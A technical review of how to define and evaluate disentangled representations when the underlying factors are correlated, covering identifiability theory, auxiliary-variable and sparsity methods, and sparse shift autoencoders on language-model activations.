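# Evaluating disentangled representations when the underlying factors are correlated in the data

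## Deciding what it means to separate correlated factors

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to represent each underlying property of the data separately. A photograph of a person, for example, depends on their height, their foot length, the lighting and the camera angle. A neural network can turn the photograph into a short list of numbers, which is disentangled if one number varies only with height, another only with foot length, and so on. Such a list is easier to interpret than one that mixes the properties, and a program that generates images from it can change one property without changing the others.

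Researchers developed most disentanglement methods, and most of the metrics used to evaluate them, on artificial image datasets in which every factor varies independently. Factors in real data are seldom independent. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. When factors are correlated, it is less obvious what a correct representation looks like, and an evaluator has to decide this before any score means much.

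Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) describe the standard setting in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. A simulator, or the world, draws values for the underlying factors z. A generator g turns them into an observation x = g(z), such as an image. The encoder being tested, f, turns the observation into a list of codes, ẑ = f(x). The evaluator knows the true factors, because a simulator produced the data or because people labelled them, and computes a score between 0 and 1 from many pairs of z and ẑ. Readers usually take a score near 1 as evidence that the encoder has recovered the factors. Joshi and colleagues argue that this inference holds only when the factors and the encoder have the structure the score relies on, and that correlation between factors is one of the things that invalidates the inference.

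### A definition in terms of functions

A representation is disentangled if each code depends on only one factor. Here, "depends" refers to the function from factors to codes, which is the generator followed by the encoder. If a code's factor stays fixed, the code must not change, however the other factors vary. Reordering or rescaling the codes preserves disentanglement because each code still depends on a single factor.

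Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, call this property modularity and use small counterexamples to show that it is not enough on its own. An encoder that returns the same constant for every image is perfectly modular but useless. So they also require explicitness, which means that some decoder can recover the factors from the codes. Explicitness is not enough on its own either. An encoder that returns the sum and the difference of height and foot length lets a decoder recover both, but each of its codes mixes the two factors.

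Being able to read each factor from a single code is not enough to show that an encoder separates the factors. Zhang and Sugiyama give the example of an encoder that copies the entire list of factors into every code. Height can be read from code 1 and foot length from code 2, but every code still depends on every factor. They also prove the converse, that a modular and explicit encoder always has a decoder that works factor by factor. Such an encoder may still store one factor in several codes. Some older definitions forbid this and others do not, so two evaluators can disagree about whether a duplicated code is a fault.

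### Foot length and body height

Unlike many other definitions, the functional definition does not refer to how often each combination of factor values occurs, and this difference matters as soon as factors correlate. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) uses foot length and body height as an example. People can imagine the two varying separately, but a network trained only on data from real people may well encode them as a single "size".

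Vidona, Bolaji and Esomchi (2026), in *Pediatric foot anthropometry and its correlation with growth assessment*, measured 389 Nigerian children aged 4 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.652 between foot length and height. An encoder that returned foot length as code 1 and height as code 2 would be disentangled, but its codes would correlate at 0.652 across these children because foot length and height do.

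Suppose a designer insists on statistically independent codes. With both quantities measured in standard deviations from their mean, the designer can keep foot length as code 1 and make code 2 equal to height minus 0.652 times foot length. This removes the correlation and, if the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, every other dependence too. But code 2 now mixes the two factors, so two children of the same height with different foot lengths get different values of it. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, stress that labels do not help here, because even an encoder trained on the true factor values cannot place correlated factors in independent codes.

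The correction also depends on the sample. In *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults*, one length of the right footprint correlates with stature at 0.792 when men and women are pooled, but at 0.547 among men alone. A code that subtracts just enough to be independent in the pooled sample will generally be correlated again among the men, even though the encoder and the men's measurements are the same. The evaluation of the encoder should not change because of this difference between samples.

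This is the main argument for defining factors by what they do. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the observation, so the definition holds under any reweighting of the data, including one that makes the factors dependent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) argues similarly, using the example of hair length and gender, which are distinct concepts but not independent. It requires that small changes in different factors push the observation in perpendicular directions. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) instead defines disentanglement by statistical independence. That definition works for data whose factors are independent, but under it no encoder could disentangle foot length from height in the Nigerian sample.

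A code that depends on only one factor, as the functional definition requires, still carries information about any factor correlated with it. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) illustrate this with fruit. If a code for shape indicates a banana, the colour is probably yellow, possibly green and hardly ever red, however perfect the encoder. No code can therefore be fully informative about shape and uninformative about colour. Their paper, *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, proposes an information-theoretic definition that allows for this by considering what a code reveals about the other factors once its own is known. Most scores use information or predictive accuracy because these can be estimated from samples, but the functional definition concerns which factors a code depends on, and this difference becomes visible only when the factors are correlated.

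### Independent, correlated and functionally dependent factors

Correlated factors cover a range of cases, and the definition of disentanglement stops working at the extreme end. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple electric circuit. Current flows through a resistor and heats it, while an ammeter, a voltmeter, a thermometer and a thermal camera take readings. The readings depend on four quantities: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V.

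If one person sets the temperature T, another sets the current I, and neither considers the other's choice, T and I are independent factors. If a thermostat links them, they become correlated factors. Knowing one then helps predict the other, but each can still vary while the other stays fixed. Here, "correlated" loosely covers any statistical dependence. For example, a factor equal to the square of another plus noise can depend heavily on it even when their correlation coefficient is exactly zero.

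Resistance is a different matter. It follows temperature by a physical law,

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)),

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. Voltage follows from Ohm's law, V = IR. These are functional dependences: one or more factors completely fix another. Joshi and colleagues count the factors that remain free and call the result the effective dimensionality,

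d_eff = d − k,

with d factors and k independent constraints. The circuit has four measurable quantities and two laws, so its effective dimensionality is two. Temperature and current together determine everything else. For factors that are merely correlated k is zero, and every factor keeps a degree of freedom of its own.

An evaluator who checks only pairwise correlations can miss a functional dependence among factors and judge the data harmless. When one factor depends on a single other, as resistance does on temperature, a plot of the two shows the relationship. But when two factors jointly determine a third, the pairwise correlations may not reveal the dependence. For example, the product of two independent factors with mean zero is uncorrelated with either one, even though together they determine it exactly.

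The distinction matters because the test for modularity requires the evaluator to change one factor while holding the rest fixed. In this circuit, nobody can change R while holding T fixed. A code that follows resistance is also a function of temperature, and there is no answer to which one it depends on until someone swaps in a different resistor, which amounts to adding R₀ as a new factor. The theoretical work rules out such cases by assumption. Zhang and Sugiyama assume, for their main definition, that every combination of factor values is possible, and Matthes and colleagues assume that each factor can move at least slightly on its own from any point. Correlated factors can satisfy both assumptions, but functionally dependent factors cannot.

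### Two factors that agree nine times in ten

A smaller example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take two binary factors, A (whether an object is large) and B (whether it is red). Each is balanced, so half the objects are large and half are red. The two agree in 90% of cases:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 45% | 5% |
| A = 1 | 5% | 45% |

For two balanced binary factors, the correlation is the share of cases where they agree minus the share where they disagree, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. All four combinations occur, so the factors have an effective dimensionality of two even though they are correlated.

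The encoder copies A into code 1 and B into code 2, so no encoder could be more disentangled. Even so, someone who sees only code 1 can guess B correctly 90% of the time, and code 1 provides about 0.53 of the one bit of information in B.

Another encoder could set code 1 equal to A and use code 2 to record whether A and B agree. A and B agree nine times in ten whether the object is large or small, so the two codes are statistically independent. They also lose no information, because B can be recovered from A and whether the two agree. But code 2 flips when either factor flips, so it mixes the two factors. Any rule that requires independent codes therefore ranks this encoder above the one that copies A and B.

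### Why separate factors that go together

One could fairly ask why a representation should separate size and colour if large objects are nearly always red. Träuble and colleagues raise this objection to their own project, and their answers concern what happens after training.

One reason to separate correlated factors is that correlations change. The relationship between foot length and height differs across age groups and countries, so a representation that has merged the two will be inaccurate when the population changes. Funke and colleagues analyzed this problem in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two factors correlate at 0.8, the observation consists of a noisy measurement of each, and a linear regression estimates the factors from the measurements. Ordinary regression gives a factor's own measurement a weight of 0.81 and the other measurement a weight of 0.14, because the other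 measurement helps cancel noise while the factors are correlated.

| Estimator | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | Variance explained at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (mixed) | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Own measurement only (separated) | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Codes forced to be independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |

Mixing is one percentage point better than separating while the correlation lasts and 3.3 points worse when it vanishes. If nothing else changes, the error of a fixed linear estimator varies linearly with the correlation, so the two perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.6, and mixing is better above that. The argument from shifting data therefore depends on how far one expects the correlation to move, and someone confident that it will stay near 0.8 has no reason here to separate the factors. Forcing the codes to be independent is the worst choice in both columns.

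Träuble and colleagues also want separate control. A good generative model should be able to draw someone with longer feet and the same height, and an analyst should be able to ask what would happen if only one factor changed. Recent work supports this only in part. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) concludes that models that cope with combinations absent from their training data must represent factors linearly and in perpendicular directions. But those directions need not line up with individual codes, so a rotated representation could also qualify. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found that even networks with disentangled codes often fail on new combinations, because a standard image decoder mixes the factors again, layer by layer, as it produces the image.

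The remaining reason is fairness. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reported that predictions built on more disentangled representations tended to be fairer with respect to a sensitive attribute, even where that attribute and the prediction target were independent. Träuble and colleagues, in a large study of models trained on correlated data, found that unfairness rises with the strength of the correlation. However, separation does not make outcomes equal across groups. Suppose B is a sensitive attribute and a decision uses only code 1 of the copying encoder. The decision is then favourable for 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Separation ensures only that two people who match on A and differ on B get the same decision.

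### Why leave them together

The simplest objection to separating correlated factors is that codes that mix them fit the training data better. Träuble and colleagues prove a version of this for variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data into codes and to generate data from codes, usually assuming that the codes are independent. If the true factors are correlated, such a model can match the distribution of its training data only by mixing the factors.

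The binary example shows why. A generator with independent, balanced codes for A and B produces each of the four combinations 25% of the time, but in the data two of them occur 45% of the time each and the other two 5% each. This mismatch adds a penalty of 0.53 bits per observation, which is exactly the information that A and B share. A generator whose codes are A and whether A and B agree has no such penalty. But the penalty comes from assuming independent codes, and a model that lets its codes depend on each other could copy A and B and fit perfectly. That objection does not apply to the regression example, where mixing helped with noise without any such assumption.

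Correlated features may also overlap because a network has limited capacity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studied networks that must represent many features in few dimensions. When features tend to occur together, the network can store them in overlapping directions so that each helps to reconstruct the other. This was especially common when dimensions were scarce and training penalised large weights. An evaluator who finds overlap between two correlated features may therefore be seeing an efficient use of limited capacity.

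Some factors don't need to be separated. An encoder for the circuit that returns only temperature and current omits half of the listed factors but loses no information. An encoder that finds voltage has also found something real, even though voltage can be calculated from the other factors. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

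Simon and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the position of a ball on a field. The position can be given as two distances along the sides or as a distance and an angle from a fixed point, and each number in one system depends on both numbers in the other. They propose choosing coordinates in which every combination of values can occur, which favours the two distances if the field is rectangular. This criterion helps less with dog colour and breed. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives these as an example of factors that cannot be strictly separated in natural data, and argues that the desirable amount of separation depends on the factors and the use.

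*CAD-VAE* (2025) offers a compromise for cases where a prediction target and a sensitive attribute overlap. It puts the information they share in a separate code and requires the two remaining codes to be independent only conditional on that shared code. A compromise is needed because a representation cannot keep every useful cue about the target and also discard everything about the attribute.

These objections are mostly about what is worth building. The functional definition still holds for factors that are merely correlated, and an evaluator can report that a representation mixes two factors without implying that it shouldn't. Because of the objections, though, the evaluator must name the factors, and the use that makes them the right ones, before scoring anything.

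### Concepts inside language models

Researchers who work with text usually speak of concepts instead of factors, such as a sentence's topic, its tense, or whether it is toxic. They usually look for these concepts in the activations of an existing language model, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text, rather than train an encoder from scratch. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare the usual tools for this.

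A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on labelled examples to predict one concept from the activations. Its output then serves as the code for that concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that encodes the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. It trains without labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards which feature, if any, corresponds to which concept.

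Steering means changing a feature inside the model and observing the effect on its later activations or output. If turning up a feature for past tense also makes the text gloomier, the feature does not give separate control over tense.

Sparse autoencoders also raise the question of the right level of description. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features from a large sparse autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and that the smaller one's list is incomplete. Neither size gives a definitive list of concepts, so Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for such units by other means or choosing the size that suits the task.

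Mueller and colleagues note that no method, with or without labels, can separate two concepts that coincide in every example unless it makes further assumptions. In theory, a couple of examples in which the concepts do not coincide are enough to make separation possible.

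## Checking what the data allow a model to recover

Examples in which two concepts do not coincide make it possible for a model to separate them, but do not guarantee that it will. Even when every combination of factor values occurs, different sets of factors can produce the same observations, and then no amount of data can determine which set is correct. An evaluator should check for this before scoring an encoder. If the training data could not have determined the factors, a low score is not evidence of careless training, and a high score may be due to luck and not recur in another training run.

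Statisticians call this problem identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. One of its counterexamples is a program that simulates coin tosses by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Neither more tosses nor a better estimation algorithm would distinguish the two settings, because the model gives both the same distribution of observations.

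Some ambiguity is harmless, such as whether height was measured in inches or centimetres, or which factor was listed first, neither of which can be determined from photographs. Each identifiability theorem therefore specifies an equivalence class, which is the set of changes it leaves open. The strongest theorems leave open only the order and scale of the factors. Slightly weaker ones let each code be any invertible function of its own factor. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this component-wise identifiability in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*. Some theorems recover only blocks of factors and allow any mixing within a block, and others recover the factors up to an invertible linear mixing of all of them.

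### Two correlated Gaussian factors

The simplest failure needs only two factors and a linear generator. Let z₁ and z₂ follow a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1, and let them correlate at 0.8. Two independent standard normal variables, w₁ and w₂, can stand in for them:

z₁ = w₁, z₂ = 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂.

A model can build these two equations into its generator and treat w₁ and w₂ as the factors. It then fits the observations exactly as well as a model with the true factors, even though w₂ mixes both of them.

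The density of (w₁, w₂) depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the pair by any angle gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal. The generator can undo the rotation, which leaves the distribution of the observations unchanged. Every angle therefore gives different codes that fit the data equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this problem is decades old in factor analysis, where statisticians call it factor rotation.

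Knowing the true correlation does not help either. Turn (w₁, w₂) through 90 degrees, apply the two equations above to the result, and the codes become

ẑ₁ = (4z₁ − 5z₂)/3, ẑ₂ = (5z₁ − 4z₂)/3.

Both codes have variance 1 and they correlate at 0.8, just as the factors do. This encoder would pass a test that requires the codes to have exactly the right joint distribution, even though each code depends on both factors.

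If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover them from data produced by a linear generator, up to order and scale. This works because, among distributions of independent factors, only a Gaussian can look the same after every rotation. But ICA assumes that the sources are independent, so there is no reason to expect it to recover correlated factors.

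### Why nonlinear generators make it worse

Images and text come from nonlinear generators. If nothing restricts such a generator, even independent, non-Gaussian factors cannot be recovered from the data. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct families of them.

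With children's foot length and height, the construction keeps foot length and replaces each child's height with its percentile among children with the same foot length. Every percentile is equally likely at every foot length, so percentile and foot length are independent, and together they still determine height. The construction works with any starting variable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd result that, if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable, such as the brightness of one pixel, could be taken for one of the underlying factors.

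Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged and make every output depend on every input. One can build such a function by converting each factor to its percentile and then to a value from a normal distribution, rotating the resulting values, and converting back. If a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation, another generator that uses the transformed factors can produce the same observations, and relative to that generator the representation is completely mixed. A method that uses only observations cannot determine which generator is real.

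Locatello and colleagues proved this for independent factors and expected it to extend to dependent ones. The percentile construction suggests how to extend the proof, by taking height percentiles within each foot length, rotating, and converting back. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that a flexible model with any fixed distribution over its codes is unidentifiable, whether or not the codes are independent. The factors are therefore unrecoverable with or without correlation, but correlation removes independence as a possible clue, and a model that assumes independent codes will fit better by mixing correlated factors.

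These results concern arbitrary generators. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure a method can exploit, but that researchers have to say what it is. In their experiments with more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Every positive result requires either more information than single observations provide or a restriction on how the factors behave.

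### Extra information about each observation

One source of information is an auxiliary variable u: something observed alongside each data point, such as a class label, a time or a place. It helps if the distribution of the factors changes with u while the generator stays the same. Two models that use it, iVAE and ICE-BeeM, both assume that the factors have a density of the form

p(z | u) = μ(z) · exp(Σᵢ Tᵢ(zᵢ)·λᵢ(u) − Γ(u)).

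Tᵢ stands for one or more fixed functions of a single factor, for example zᵢ and zᵢ² for a normal distribution. The weights λᵢ(u) change with the auxiliary variable, and Γ(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. The two models differ in the function μ, which does not change with u.

In iVAE, the variational autoencoder that Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proposed, μ must be a product of separate functions, one for each factor. The factors are then independent once u is known, though they may still correlate in the pooled data. If u is a child's age, for example, the model allows for any correlation between height and foot length that comes from older children being bigger. But taller children surely also have longer feet than shorter children of the same age, and the model does not allow for that.

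The proof subtracts the log density of the observations at one value of u from the log density at another. The generator contributes the same term to both, so it cancels, leaving a sum of terms that each involve one factor. With n factors and k functions per factor, nk + 1 suitable values of u give enough of these equations to determine the functions Tᵢ up to an invertible linear mixing. For example, two factors whose means and variances both change would need five values.

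Removing the linear mixing requires a further condition. If both zᵢ and zᵢ² appear among the functions, a mixed code can be ruled out because its square contains the product z₁z₂, which no sum of one-factor functions can reproduce. The guarantee then becomes component-wise. But Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues prove that the linear mixing remains if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change. An age label that shifts the factors' averages but not their spread is therefore not enough for a test that requires one code per factor.

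The published version of the iVAE paper also included a proof of recovery for discrete observations, such as text. The researchers later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, but they still report experiments that suggest recovery is possible.

*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that μ be a product. The factors can then depend on each other in any way, provided that μ is the same for every value of u and that u changes each factor separately. Subtracting the log densities at two values of u removes both μ and the generator, so the same strategy works. Under conditions similar to iVAE's, the guarantee is again component-wise.

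The correlation between factors can vary even when μ is fixed. In the ICE-BeeM simulations, μ is a correlated normal distribution, and each segment of the data adds its own amount to each factor's precision (one divided by the factor's variance when the others are held fixed). For two factors with a baseline correlation of 0.8 and unit variances, adding 5 to both precisions lowers the correlation to 0.29, and adding 5 to only one lowers it to 0.48. These three settings would be enough to satisfy the theorem's condition on the number of values of u. With five factors, ICE-BeeM recovered dependent factors better than iVAE and another earlier method, most clearly when the generator had four layers.

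Sometimes the extra information is itself one of the factors. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, give the example of a robot arm with one joint angle that a program can read from the image. Conditioning on this angle can make the movements of the joints before it independent of those after it. The factors then form groups that are independent of each other, though factors within a group remain dependent. Kim and colleagues prove that a model can recover each group as a block if the generator preserves volume, which is a strict requirement. They also show that conditioning on more observed factors can merge blocks, because two independent factors that jointly influence a third become dependent when the third is conditioned on. Their method therefore uses a causal graph, assumed to be known, to search for the subset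 of observed factors that gives the finest blocks.

### Sparse mechanisms

A second kind of result uses the way factors influence one another, usually over time. Suppose that tomorrow's z₁ is 0.9 times today's z₁ plus a random shock, and tomorrow's z₂ is 0.5 times today's z₂ plus another shock. The shocks may be correlated, so the factors may be too. This system has two links, from each factor to its own future. After a 45-degree rotation, it has four, because each code depends on its own past with weight 0.7 and on the other code's past with weight 0.2 or −0.2, depending on the direction of rotation.

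Choosing the representation with the fewest links therefore recovers the original factors, up to order and scale. This works only because the factors have different coefficients. If both coefficients were 0.9, the rotated codes would also have two links, and the choice between them and the original factors would be arbitrary.

Results for nonlinear models follow the same idea but need stronger conditions. Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity*, describe the IDOL method, which relies on sparse links and sufficiently varied effects of the past and needs no auxiliary variable. Their own method uses an auxiliary variable, such as a season or an operating condition, and assumes that it changes the distribution of the random shocks. Factors may influence each other across time steps and within the same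 step.

Yamada and colleagues again subtract log densities at different values of the auxiliary variable, so that the generator drops out. If these differences vary enough, a code can mix a factor only with an "intimate neighbour", meaning a second factor linked to the first and to everything else the first is linked to. Removing this last mixing requires a past or future factor linked to only one of the two. If the model also learns no more links than really exist, the guarantee is component-wise.

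Their theorem does not apply when two factors share a hidden common cause, which is a frequent reason for correlation in practice. It also cannot cover linear systems in which factors influence each other within a time step.

### Interventions and changing environments

Laboratory researchers can often change a system and observe it again. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, while a soft intervention changes how the factor responds to them, as when biologists use RNA interference to reduce a gene's activity. Many theorems require that each intervention affect a single factor, or that researchers know which interventions affect the same one.

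*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) drops these requirements. Each environment may change several factors at once through soft interventions, and the changed factors need not be known. The generator can be any smooth invertible function, as long as it is the same in every environment. However, each factor must be a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise (a second theorem also lets the size of the noise vary), every combination of factor values must be possible, and the environments must differ enough. For two factors, one of which causes the other, these conditions require at least eight environments.

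The proof uses derivatives of the log density of the factors. If the mixed second derivative for two factors is zero everywhere, they are independent given all the others, so second derivatives show which factors are linked but not the direction of the links. To find the direction, Ng and colleagues use third derivatives. When a factor causes nothing else and has Gaussian noise, the second derivative of the log density with respect to it is constant, so differentiating once more gives zero. This identifies the factor as the last in the causal order. The proof then removes it and repeats the step with the rest until the whole causal graph is known.

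The factors themselves are recovered less cleanly, because each code may depend on both its own factor and that factor's "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly cause everything the factor causes. If height influences foot length and foot length influences nothing, height is a surrounding parent of foot length. Under the theorem, the code for height then depends only on height, but the code for foot length may also depend on height to any degree.

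If foot length is replaced by foot length minus half of height, the new quantity is still a function of height plus noise, with a slightly different function, and soft changes to the mechanism cannot reveal the replacement. A better proof would therefore not remove the ambiguity. Under the functional definition of disentanglement, an encoder can achieve everything the theorem guarantees and still mix the two factors. An earlier result by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which makes no assumption about the noise, does not rule out mixing in either code in this example.

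### Grouped observations

Sometimes the observations come in groups, each with its own factors and its own generator. A camera might record z₁ and z₂ while a microphone records z₃ and z₄. Let all four have variance 1, with z₁ and z₃ correlated at 0.8, z₂ and z₄ at 0.4, and the other pairs uncorrelated. If z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian, a rotation of them cannot be detected from the camera's data alone, but it changes how the camera's codes correlate with the microphone's. After a 45-degree rotation, each camera code has a correlation of 0.57 with z₃ and 0.28 with z₄ in absolute value, so there are four non-zero correlations instead of two. Only the original factors, up to order and sign, give just two. In this case the dependence between factors makes them recoverable, provided that the two correlations differ.

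Morioka and Hyvärinen (2024) developed a nonlinear version of this idea, G-CaRL. It requires known groups but no interventions or auxiliary variable, and its guarantee is component-wise. Yamada and colleagues note that when the groups are successive time steps, the method recovers causal relations between steps but not within a step.

In a related setting, the data contain several views of the same scene, and the views share factors. Kim and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues (2024) that recovers the shared factors only as a block. An evaluator can test whether that block contains the shared information, but has no reason to expect a separate code for each factor.

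### Factors that fill a square

Correlated factors can have the same support as independent ones, meaning that the same combinations of values can occur, but with different frequencies. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each lie between −1 and 1. In 90% of cases they have the same sign, with both positive as often as both negative. The other 10% is split equally between the two opposite-sign quadrants, and all points within a quadrant are equally likely. The factors then have a correlation of 0.6, but every combination of values in their ranges can still occur.

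Now rotate by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The square becomes a diamond. When ẑ₁ takes its largest value, √2, both factors are at their maximum and ẑ₂ must be 0. When ẑ₁ is 0, ẑ₂ can be anything from −√2 to √2. The range of one code depends on the value of the other, so the support is no longer a rectangle aligned with the axes.

The two mixed codes are uncorrelated because z₁ and z₂ have equal variances, so we would choose the mixed codes if we required uncorrelated codes. Requiring a rectangular support instead leads to the correct choice, z₁ and z₂.

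The same reasoning applies to every invertible linear mixing. The mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides point in the new directions of z₁ and z₂. These sides are parallel to the axes only if each code depends on a single factor, so the mixing can only reorder, rescale and shift the factors. For a rotation through an angle θ, the codes fill 1/(1 + |sin 2θ|) of the surrounding rectangle, which is 100% at 0 degrees, 75% at 10 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees.

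ICE-BeeM makes a closely related argument. One of its theorems requires the codes to cover exactly the non-negative values, because a rotation would make some of them negative. Neither argument requires the factors to be independent.

Support cannot reveal a rotation of Gaussian factors, because they fill the entire plane before and after it. It also misses some nonlinear mixing. For example, a function can swirl the points near the centre of the square and leave those near the edge alone, so the codes are mixed but still fill the square. Support can also miss mixing between two binary factors that agree nine times in ten. An encoder that records the first factor and whether the two agree produces all four combinations, just as the true factors do. Support is therefore most useful after another result has reduced the ambiguity to linear mixing. Ahuja and colleagues (2023) combine the two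 steps for bounded factors and polynomial generators.

The last limit is sample size, since the corners that distinguish a square from a diamond may be nearly empty. In the example, a square with sides of 0.1 in a corner where the factors have opposite signs contains 0.05% of the data, so a thousand observations would put about one point in the two corners combined. With a stronger correlation, or with factors like height and foot length where extreme mismatches do not occur, the support may not be a rectangle. Methods that train a model to give its codes a rectangular support have the same limits.

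### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

For language models, the most direct theory of this kind concerns differences between texts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) subtract a model's activations for one text from its activations for another. Their example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of their five concepts. A sparse shift autoencoder encodes the difference between activations as a list of as few changes as possible, then reconstructs the difference from that list. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes and reconstructs the activations themselves.

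The theory makes four assumptions. Activations are a linear function of the concepts. The concepts that change in at least one pair have linearly independent directions in the activations, so there can be no more of these concepts than activation dimensions. Together, the observed changes span the directions of all these concepts. Finally, for any two of these concepts, some pairs differ in one but not the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

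A language model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case no linear function can recover all of them from the activations. Subtracting activations helps because concepts that stay the same cancel, so only the concepts that change need to fit within the model's dimensions.

Perfect reconstruction under the first three assumptions recovers the changes up to an invertible linear mixing. The requirement to use few changes then resolves this mixing. Suppose that 10% of pairs change only concept 1, 10% change only concept 2, and 80% change both by unrelated amounts δ₁ and δ₂. The table gives the number of codes that change in each kind of pair.

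| Codes | Only concept 1 changes | Only concept 2 changes | Both change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ and δ₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| δ₁ and δ₁ + δ₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₁ − δ₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The separate codes are the sparsest, even though the concepts usually change together. Joshi and colleagues prove in general that any linear mixing other than reordering and rescaling increases the average number of changes. If every pair changed both concepts, all three rows would average 2.0 and sparsity would not favour any of them. With three or more concepts, no pair has to change only one concept. For example, with three concepts, pairs that change 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 are enough.

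Many concepts violate the condition on the sizes of the changes. Suppose toxicity and a topic are each either present or absent, and whenever both change, they appear or disappear together. Then δ₁ = δ₂ in 80% of pairs. The codes δ₁ − δ₂ and δ₂ average only 1.1 changes per pair, because the first is zero whenever both concepts change. Selecting for sparsity would therefore favor these codes over the true ones, even though the first mixes the two concepts. Showing that yes-or-no concepts can be recovered requires either a different argument or data in which the two concepts do not appear and disappear together.

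Joshi and colleagues tested the theory on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. On a small constructed dataset with two correlated concepts, the average correlation between concepts and their matching codes was 0.90 for sparse shift autoencoders, 0.58 for a large pretrained sparse autoencoder, and 0.77 for linear probes trained with labels. Each pair in that dataset changes only one concept, so the dataset satisfies the variety condition by design. On texts about refusing requests, which were not designed to satisfy the theory, the average correlation was 0.62 for sparse shift autoencoders, 0.61 for the pretrained autoencoder, and 0.90 for the probes.

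The theorem also assumes that the number of codes equals the number of changing concepts, and it limits how many codes change. The experiments with language models instead used as many codes as the activations have dimensions, and training penalised the total size of the changes, which is easier to optimise. Increasing the number of codes beyond the number of concepts substantially weakened the match between codes and individual concepts, but it made steering more accurate.

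Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not have this guarantee. Joshi and colleagues note that classical results about sparse codes require the feature directions to be approximately uncorrelated, which may not hold for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness.

### Which assumptions an evaluator can check

Evaluators usually know the true factors, so they can check many assumptions directly. For iVAE, they can compute the correlation between factors at each value of the auxiliary variable. A clear correlation within an age group, for example, violates the model's assumption of conditional independence, although a correlation near zero does not prove independence. For ICE-BeeM with Gaussian factors, they can check whether the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix are the same in every environment. They can also plot the support of the factors and, for paired observations,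 count how often each factor changes while each other factor stays the same. For binary concepts, these counts form a table, and an empty cell means the theorem does not apply.

A condition can also hold in theory but help little in practice. In the example with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5, a rotation creates new links of strength 0.2. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.89, the factors are still identifiable, but the new links have a strength of only 0.005 and would be hard to detect in a realistic sample. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) makes this kind of problem measurable for systems whose mechanisms change gradually, such as a car entering a bend. It replaces an abstract condition on variability with a check that the differences between mechanisms are linearly independent. Its bound on the error in recovering the mixture of mechanisms grows as those differences become more alike, and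 users can estimate the quantities in the bound from data.

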